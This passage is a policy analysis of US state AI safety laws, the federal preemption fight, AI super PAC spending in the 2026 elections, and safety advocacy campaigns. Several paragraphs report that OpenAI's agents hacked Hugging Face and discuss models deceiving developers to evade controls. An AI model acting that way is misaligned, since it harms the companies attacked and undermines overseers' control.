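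MultiState had predicted in October that Newsom's signature would make it easier for Hochul to sign, and that she might use her power to bring the two laws closer together. It thought this would help supporters, because companies' main argument for having Congress override state laws is that they form a patchwork, and that argument is less convincing if two large states have nearly the same rules.

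The best evidence for critics of SB 53, though, comes from New York. The legislature there had passed a stronger bill, and California's weaker law gave Governor Hochul an existing text to use in cutting it back. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the bill or signed more of the original, and the companies would have lobbied her in either case.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, ten months after California enacted SB 53. The Illinois law requires annual audits. SB 1047 contained the same requirement and Newsom's experts recommended it, but California removed it from SB 53.

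The Illinois law fits the supporters' account of SB 53 as a first step. Once a company has to publish a safety plan, an auditor can check the company against it, and a legislator who proposes audits is adding one duty to an existing system. SB 53 did not necessarily cause the Illinois law, because the idea of auditing AI companies was already familiar and Illinois might have adopted it anyway. But SB 53 does not appear to have limited what states could require.

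As with the White House accord, much depends on who the auditors are, and few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both of September 2026, began as different answers to that problem. As first drafted in 2025, AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state license private organisations to certify AI systems as safe, and would have given companies with a certificate some protection against lawsuits.

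McNerney's original SB 813 offered companies legal protection they badly wanted, but only if they first accepted outside checks. That makes it a more interesting bargain than SB 53. Companies gave up nothing in return when audit requirements were dropped in 2025. Certifiers could, however, compete for customers by being lenient, and victims would then lose the chance to sue and gain very little safety. Such a system depends on the state being willing to revoke certifiers' licences.

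### What the 2026 incidents changed

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident was an early test of the law's reporting rule and exposed a gap in it. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but a company has much room to dispute whether an incident meets that test. OpenAI could therefore probably have argued that it had no duty to report the incident to California.

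This would have been much harder under SB 1047. The bill's June 2024 version defined incidents to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, and developers would have had 72 hours to report one. The original RAISE Act had similar language. States therefore gave up at least one duty in negotiations that covered almost exactly what happened, as critics pointed out at the time. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute warned in 2025 that stolen weights could be an early sign of losing control of a model, and that waiting for injuries would be too late.

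The incidents had less effect on the laws of 2026 than one might expect from the dates. Illinois legislators normally finish their regular session at the end of May, so they had almost certainly voted on SB 315 before the hack, which at most made the governor's decision easier. The two California bills are more likely to have been affected, because the legislature was still sitting in August. Both had been waiting since early 2025, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The incidents plausibly helped them, but legislators may also have acted on them because the two-year session was ending.

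### Whose concerns the laws address

Ball thought SB 53 would do little for the average American, who worries more about jobs or about chatbots that help teenagers kill themselves than about how a company guards against biological weapons. Newsom's other decisions that autumn support Ball's view. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred developers from making children's chatbots that risked emotional or psychological harm. He did sign a milder bill on companion chatbots.

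Few parents had heard of SB 53, but many would have cared about AB 1064, so AB 1064 would have had the better chance if public concern had decided the matter. The companies could accept SB 53, which mostly required them to publish documents they already shared in some form, whereas AB 1064 could have kept them from offering a popular product to teenagers. Public Press cites a survey by TechEquity, a group that campaigns for strong AI laws, in which 70% of Californians wanted such laws. Newsom could not have learned from that result which of the two bills to sign, even if the poll had been perfect.

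## The fight over federal preemption and the money in the 2026 elections

Congress can override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In May 2025, before any of them had passed, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, with the support of the White House and much of the industry. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### The ten-year moratorium

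Supporters had good reasons to put the moratorium in the budget bill. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. The bill also contained the president's tax cuts, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium would have to hold up tax cuts that nearly the whole party wanted. Few people were likely to notice a passage on AI among a thousand pages about taxes and health care.

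This worked in the House. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opposition gathered only after the House had passed the bill by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

The people who then organised against it agreed on little else. Sanders, Senator Ed Markey and union leaders opposed it from the left, and Bannon and Greene from the populist right. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that they supported the bill and Trump's AI plans but opposed losing their power to protect their citizens. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress opposing it, since they enforce many of the laws at risk. Child-safety campaigners wanted to keep the protections they had recently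 won. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass some, and her legislature would not meet again for two years.

Safety groups such as ARI lobbied alongside them, but no state had a frontier safety law yet. Most of the coalition was defending laws on other subjects, such as deepfakes and children's use of chatbots. The moratorium would have banned nearly all state AI laws, which helped its opponents because each group had something to lose.

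Opponents needed 51 senators to remove the moratorium. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were among the Republicans who broke with their party, so Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was in a strong position. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices.

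Ted Cruz, who led the effort to keep the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that cut it to five years and exempted some laws. Woolf reports that Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then moved to strip out the whole provision. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied against the moratorium, recalls that at about one in the morning everyone realised it lacked the votes.

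The 99 to 1 result therefore exaggerates how strongly the Senate opposed the moratorium. Once supporters knew they had lost, they had no reason to go on record for an unpopular provision, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The contest was over the votes of a handful of Republicans. The coalition got a few senators to act on an opinion that most voters held, though few voters were following the issue closely. Few voters want to bar states from regulating AI, so this was not a case of a minority defeating a majority.

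### The defence bill and the December order

That autumn House Republican leaders tried again, with Trump's public support, using the annual defence bill, which Congress also has to pass. Thirty-six attorneys general and several Republican governors objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. The rules were less favourable this time because a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked it by themselves, though only by holding up money for the armed forces.

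On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some leftover federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where the two conflict.

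None of these steps repealed anything, but they may have discouraged states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had a bill much like SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and Governor Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court ruled. Polis had already turned against such laws, so the lawsuits may only have helped him do what he wanted.

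Pressure failed elsewhere. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. The White House could influence state leaders who belonged to its party or already doubted the law. It had less influence over Republican primary voters, although Utahns may have chosen Fiefia for reasons unrelated to AI.

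### Why the coalition has no federal law of its own

The coalition's members could stop the moratorium just by objecting to the same few paragraphs. For a federal law, they would have to decide which state powers to give up and what to ask for in return, and they want different things.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of four leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). And 203 state lawmakers from 42 states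 warned that companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down.

An advocate who cared only about catastrophic risk might have been tempted by the offer, because California had dropped audits from SB 53 and Illinois had not yet enacted its own audit requirement. A child-safety group would have gained very little from audits of frontier developers, and might have had to defend its state laws against lawsuits.

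Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, divides the coalition differently. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it leaves states free to protect minors and to regulate the people and businesses that use AI. But it would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Child-safety groups could accept that more easily than safety advocates, whose state laws consist mostly of such requirements.

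*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports three widely differing positions from a Washington conference on 1 December. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks but wants states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers of CCIA wants one standard for all fifty states, because inconsistent rules are expensive, especially for small firms. Using its own assumptions, his association estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

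In November, Trahan proposed an alternative called "floor preemption", in which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. This would satisfy Butler more than it would satisfy Schruers, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

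Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, so a law that simply overrides the states is unlikely to pass the House. To pass a safety law, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. Each side can therefore block the other's preferred bill, which leaves most of the initiative with the states. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November.

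The defence bill may still include a different kind of AI rule. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. A must-pass bill can also help advocates of restrictions, if the restriction appeals to people who worry about national security.

### Election money as a threat

After losing in the Senate, the industry's investors tried to change who sat in Congress and to deter members from opposing them. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants a single national rule in place of state laws. It planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio (Fortune, 2025). The first three now have frontier safety laws.

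The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake raised a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry opposed and to reward friendly ones in both parties. Much of the fund's value comes from deterring candidates with money the committee never has to spend.

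To use invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a hostile committee will target her if she sponsors an AI bill, and that its advertisements would raise her risk of defeat by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then adds 2 points to her risk. If the committee publicly defeats another sponsor, she may put her chance of being next at 30%, which triples the added risk to 6 points even though the committee has spent nothing in her district. If a rival fund promises to defend sponsors, and its help would cut the damage from 20 points to 5, the added risk falls to 1.5 points.

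Former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Two populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they saw as close to the AI industry. In October the campaign group Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, as Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

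### Who paid, and how much

Most figures in the table come from election filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The win counts for the two large networks come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) gives the sums for the two populist committees, and Gage gives those committees' results.

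| Network | Main donors | Spending | Largest target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each | $37.3 million by 22 November | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic, at least $40 million to a linked nonprofit; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million | $23.3 million by 22 October | $13.2 million for Alex Bores | 10 of 17 candidates won |
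| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | $1.2 million by mid-October | Candidates backed by Leading the Future | All 5 general-election targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | $4 million announced | Six Republicans | All 6 targets lost |

The groups claim to have raised much more than their filings show. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but the filings show $80.8 million by late November. Pledges and gifts to its nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors, could account for some of the gap. A group that wants to frighten legislators also has a reason to announce the largest total it can defend.

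The safety side as a whole probably spent more than the industry, as is widely reported, with a good deal of help from allies outside Public First, but the counts differ. Public First says it spent over $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Gage, using a tracker of election filings, puts safety and populist committees together at $44.4 million and industry committees at $27.9 million. But in data from another tracker, Citation Needed, Leading the Future spent more than the Public First network, even allowing for the month between the two copies of the data. The filings in these trackers cover spending for or against particular federal candidates, so they would not include a transfer such as the $3 million that Public First gave in October to another committee supporting Scott Wiener.

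Both networks were small beside Fairshake, which spent $166 million, and Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so heavily Democratic that the primary on 23 June was the decisive contest. Leading the Future treated the race as a chance to make an example of him and put over a fifth of its recorded spending into opposing him. The Public First network put more than half of its recorded spending into supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

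Bores's defeat is the strongest evidence for the power of industry money, but the safety side spent about 60% more in the race and still lost. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The result kept a knowledgeable opponent of Leading the Future out of Congress but did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. No one can say whether Bores would have won without the advertisements. A few weeks later, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

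Leading the Future also lost support because of the attack. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the safety network, said it raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, and its organisers credited anger at the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 blamed for its veto, said through a spokesman that he wouldn't donate again. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin. Their newsletter had reported on OpenAI's links to Leading the Future's network and may have added to the backlash.

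Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that the industry's fundraising also made AI a more visible issue for voters. This weakened one of the industry's advantages, since in Culpepper's account business benefits when an issue gets little public attention.

### Retreat from the general election

The two large networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, Sledge found, but by 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the committees held back because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. But the Public First network, whose message was popular, also slowed down. Its recorded spending rose only from $20.8 million by July (Citation Needed's *Networks*) to $23.3 million by late October. General elections also cost more and are decided on many other issues, so a single-issue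 committee may get more for its money in a primary.

Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. That spending makes more sense as a way to get access to people who were sure to be in Congress than as a way to decide who won. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

The network made one large exception in the final weeks, when two of its committees put about $5 million into the South Carolina Senate race for Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics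 was clearly not working, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

### Wins, and what money had to do with them

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, yet most accounts call the election a defeat for the industry. The percentages are misleading because committees choose which races to spend on. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI committees together had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, though much of the committees' money came from crypto.

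The populist committees' perfect record has the same weakness. They listed eleven targets but only ten people, because both committees opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nearly all were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so several would probably have lost anyway. The national swing to the Democrats can't easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, though, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

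Public First's results come closest to testing whether money or message decided races, because the network supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. The Democrats it supported won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, but most of the Republicans lost. If Public First's money or message had decided these races, party should have mattered less. The Democrat also won in Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, whom the pro-industry group Leading the Future had supported in the primary, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

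Voters also had other concerns. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that they were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections. The money may still have had an effect, since a few million dollars can matter in a close primary. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary after Public First's network spent $1.6 million supporting her.

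A donor whose candidate wins may still not get the policies it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". The group also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. How such members vote on AI bills will be a better measure of the money's influence, but no major AI bill has yet reached the new Congress.

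### The objection that Anthropic pays

Critics say the safety side is also an industry campaign. In June, Public First Action reported raising more than $80 million in all. Anthropic had given $20 million by then and later gave at least $20 million more, so it may have supplied around two-fifths of the group's money. Citation Needed reports the suspicion that Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its own business, which is close to Ferguson's warning about a regulatory "moat".

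Anthropic said that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast sums went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). It also barred Public First Action from using the company's money on elections, according to Sledge. That condition has limited effect, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for its other work can put more of its remaining funds into campaigns. The condition also doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff, and Dario Amodei gave the network's super PACs $1 million of his own money.

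The rules that Public First supports would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and the laws in California and New York exempt small companies from most duties. So the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups is weak for those laws, though it could be stronger for others. A more serious worry is that the network might avoid campaigning for a halt to frontier development, because a group that depends on a frontier developer would find that much harder than campaigning for audits and incident reports.

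Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which wants less money in politics, told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that he would prefer that none of these committees existed, but since they do, he would rather some of the money supported regulation. Guardrails Alliance takes a harder line and says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may have to refuse help from Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

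## Persuading officials or building a public movement

Advocates can use campaign money to reward or frighten legislators, but legislators don't learn from it why an AI system might be dangerous. Some safety advocates think officials would act if somebody explained the risk to them plainly. Others expect officials to act only for reasons they already have, or only when voters would punish them for doing nothing.

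### Briefing legislators about extinction

The non-profit ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and tells legislators openly that the technology could cause human extinction. Its advisers write to British politicians without an introduction, brief those who reply one at a time, and ask each to sign a public statement. In it, signatories describe superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. ControlAI then encourages them to speak in debates or propose amendments.

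ControlAI's campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and won 125 signatures, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters before meeting ControlAI signed. The paper's authors, lgonza and a co-author, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They disclose a conflict of interest, since both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

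Their figures support "fastest" better than "most efficient". About three ControlAI advisers worked on Parliament for sixteen months, or four staff-years in total, and gained 31 signatures per staff-year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in five and a half years. It had one or two people working on Parliament, so its rate was between 22 and 45 per staff-year. But Zero Hour had a familiar cause and 75,000 registered supporters, while ControlAI had to introduce a subject few politicians had thought about.

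The signatures have led to much more publicity than policy. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. In September the government rejected proposals for an AI "kill switch". It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

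That month Sobel also introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. It would ban superintelligence, restrict the steps that lead to it, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

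The same letter asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, and on this point the government did act. On 30 November Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His guardrails include openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but they fall far short of a ban.

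Burnham had reasons for the change besides ControlAI's briefings. The AI Security Institute had told him that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools to disrupt the Department for Work and Pensions, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. The institute seems to have influenced him most. ControlAI's briefings may have made the statement less risky for him, since many MPs had already said something stronger.

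Access to ministers is where ControlAI is weakest. lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. Backbench MPs are more willing to meet a stranger, but they don't run departments. The campaign has since gained better connections. Luciana Berger, a peer and former MP, now leads its push in London, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

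### How convinced are policymakers?

A politician can sign a statement without believing much of it. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, describes four stages of conviction. Policymakers at Level 0 know that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1 they are convinced of the problem themselves, and at Level 2 they push for safety measures. At Level 3 they keep pushing even when it means sacrificing something or being isolated.

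Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached Level 0. He rates the US Congress somewhat higher. He counts 40 members, or 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and about three at Level 3.

He adds that the number who have spoken publicly has risen from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. Those figures are inconsistent, because growth from five members to 40 is three doublings, which would take about 16 months at that rate, not more than three years. The faster rate may describe only the recent growth, and the figure includes anyone who has talked about the subject, whatever they said.

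Segerie thinks conviction is low because people so rarely have the conversation. One advocacy group estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would like at least as many advocates as researchers. He also thinks advocates censor themselves. About ten organisations, most of which had called for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The draft didn't name a single risk, and CeSIA refused to sign it.

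Segerie's most striking figure is that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation contained the word "takeover". A reader searched for the idea instead of the word and found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about ten of them discussed extinction or permanent human disempowerment. The subject was marginal even at 7%, but searching for one word considerably understated how often it came up.

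Segerie also doubts that one meeting can change a mind. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. ControlAI's 48.5% is more striking, but it measures signatures rather than changes in attitude. Politicians who agree to a briefing may already be partly persuaded, and the statement asks for something the government had already promised. A better test of conviction would be how many signatories vote against their own party on an AI bill.

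Dean Ball explains officials' lack of interest differently. He says that many people in global policy circles have heard about artificial general intelligence and dismiss it, partly because they see it as an American idea. If he is right, more briefings will achieve little. Segerie answers that this calls for messengers who are independent of American companies. Such messengers might help with officials who distrust the current ones, but they won't persuade those who have understood the argument and disagree.

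### Using goals that officials already have

Whittlestone's approach avoids this problem because officials who don't worry about extinction can still want growth or security. She insists that these other benefits be genuine rather than a pretext for safety policy. For example, government support for AI that speeds up vaccine development would serve an innovation agenda and protect people against engineered pathogens.

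Trump's June 2026 order supports her argument, since his officials introduced reviews of new models without adopting the safety movement's worldview. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests that large majorities in both parties might now support making companies protect their models from Chinese theft. Such a law would improve both safety and national security.

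Segerie objects that a policy adopted without its underlying reason is easy to abandon, because when circumstances change, nobody in the ministry can explain why it should stay. He found that Claude Mythos made ministers' advisers more interested in cyberattacks but not in other risks, and some asked him whether the model was just hype. Whittlestone's approach also can't achieve everything advocates want, because a government whose main goal is growth has no reason of its own to pause AI development.

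### The case for public pressure

PauseAI is a protest group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful models until it is safe to continue. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has argued since 2023 that the safety movement relies too heavily on people inside companies and government, who depend on the goodwill of the organisations they hope to restrain. Public pressure would give legislators a reason to resist lobbyists and give companies a reason to accept outside testing that they could otherwise refuse.

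Elmore used to work on animal welfare, where meat companies made concessions to moderate groups partly because the alternative was a harsher campaign. She thinks "pause" is a better slogan than "regulate", which could mean almost anything. A pause would also make companies prove their next model is safe, whereas now critics have to prove it is dangerous.

The public wants to slow AI down, but PauseAI has not yet turned that support into large crowds. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Elmore has said that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

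Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he notes that Britain abolished the trade even though it was deeply embedded in the economy. But abolition came twenty years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't rely on a campaign that takes that long.

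Elmore worries most about partisanship. She wrote that if Trump called for a pause, his opponents might see the idea as his and reject it. To avoid this, she wants a movement broad enough that people don't identify it with either party. PauseAI's American branch accepts anyone who agrees with its solution, whatever their reason for worrying about AI.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht sees that breadth as the danger. He thinks the safety field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Officials who associate researchers with what he calls "crackpot protesters" may stop listening to them. A movement that experts and donors build on purpose can also look manufactured. The investor Marc Andreessen already dismisses attempts to tell the public about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for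 with "unaccountable dark money".

Leicht expects a movement to drift from its founders' aims as well. In *Press Play To Continue*, he points out that people worried about jobs or the environment have bigger constituencies than people worried about catastrophe, so they would win most arguments over the details of a bill. Politicians facing an election would pass a national moratorium, claim victory and leave the international treaty for later. Computing power, money and researchers would then move to other countries, perhaps ones where voters have no say.

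This is a serious objection, because PauseAI agrees that a pause has to be global. Leicht would instead start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, build up independent auditing, and then correct the problems auditors find. His plan requires much less of politicians than a pause does, but it depends on having enough time to learn from each step. Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years could accept all his political arguments and still think his plan is too slow.

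He may also overrate how much choice advocates have. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that organise will shape what it does. Public anger about data centres grew without much help from safety researchers. If those researchers stay away, the anger will remain but be less likely to lead to rules about dangerous models.

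### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A radical group can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or discredit everyone who seems to share its cause. Social scientists call both outcomes radical flank effects. Social Change Lab found that the public disliked Insulate Britain's tactic of blocking major roads to demand better home insulation, but that the protests greatly raised the issue's profile. The lab credits this with helping moderate groups win policy changes. Energy bills were soaring soon afterwards, though, which would have made insulation more popular anyway.

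Experiments can separate a protest's effects from those of events like these. In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described imaginary animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. Support for a moderate group rose when a second group in the same movement used radical tactics such as property destruction. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. PauseAI has radical demands but forbids its members to break the law, so the finding gives little reason to expect it to raise support for moderate AI groups. The participants read about clearly separate groups, whereas people who follow the news often can't tell one AI campaign from another.

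This confusion matters most after violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI had no part in the attack and condemned it at once, but reporters still had a reason to mention the group. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab warns that violence can make a whole movement feel tarnished.

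Leicht has another reason to doubt that radicals will help. Moderates can benefit only if they want a milder version of the same policy, and he saw none who did. When Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres in spring 2026, moderate Democrats attacked the whole idea, and one called it "idiocy".

Events since then have weakened his argument. By December Congress had three serious bills or drafts that would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three are milder than the pause bill from Sanders and Casar, and the pause campaign may have helped by making licensing look moderate. But OpenAI's agents had also hacked another company, and Democrats had won an election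 in which AI was an issue, so nobody can say how much of the shift the campaign caused.

### Joining other people's causes

Others would take Elmore's idea further and build the movement around jobs, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, says advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". McCoy thinks people already harmed by AI will fight hardest. The message experiments support their approach, since extinction was the message least likely to make people act.

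Sherman's career shows one risk of speaking to an angry public. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down. For a group that depends on its reputation with officials, the harm from one such clip can outweigh the benefit of a rally.

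Allies may also believe claims that experts know are false. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects passionate newcomers who understand the subject poorly to overwhelm any alliance, citing the argument over data centres' water use. Experts lose credibility if they repeat a weak claim to please an ally, but correcting it may drive the ally away.

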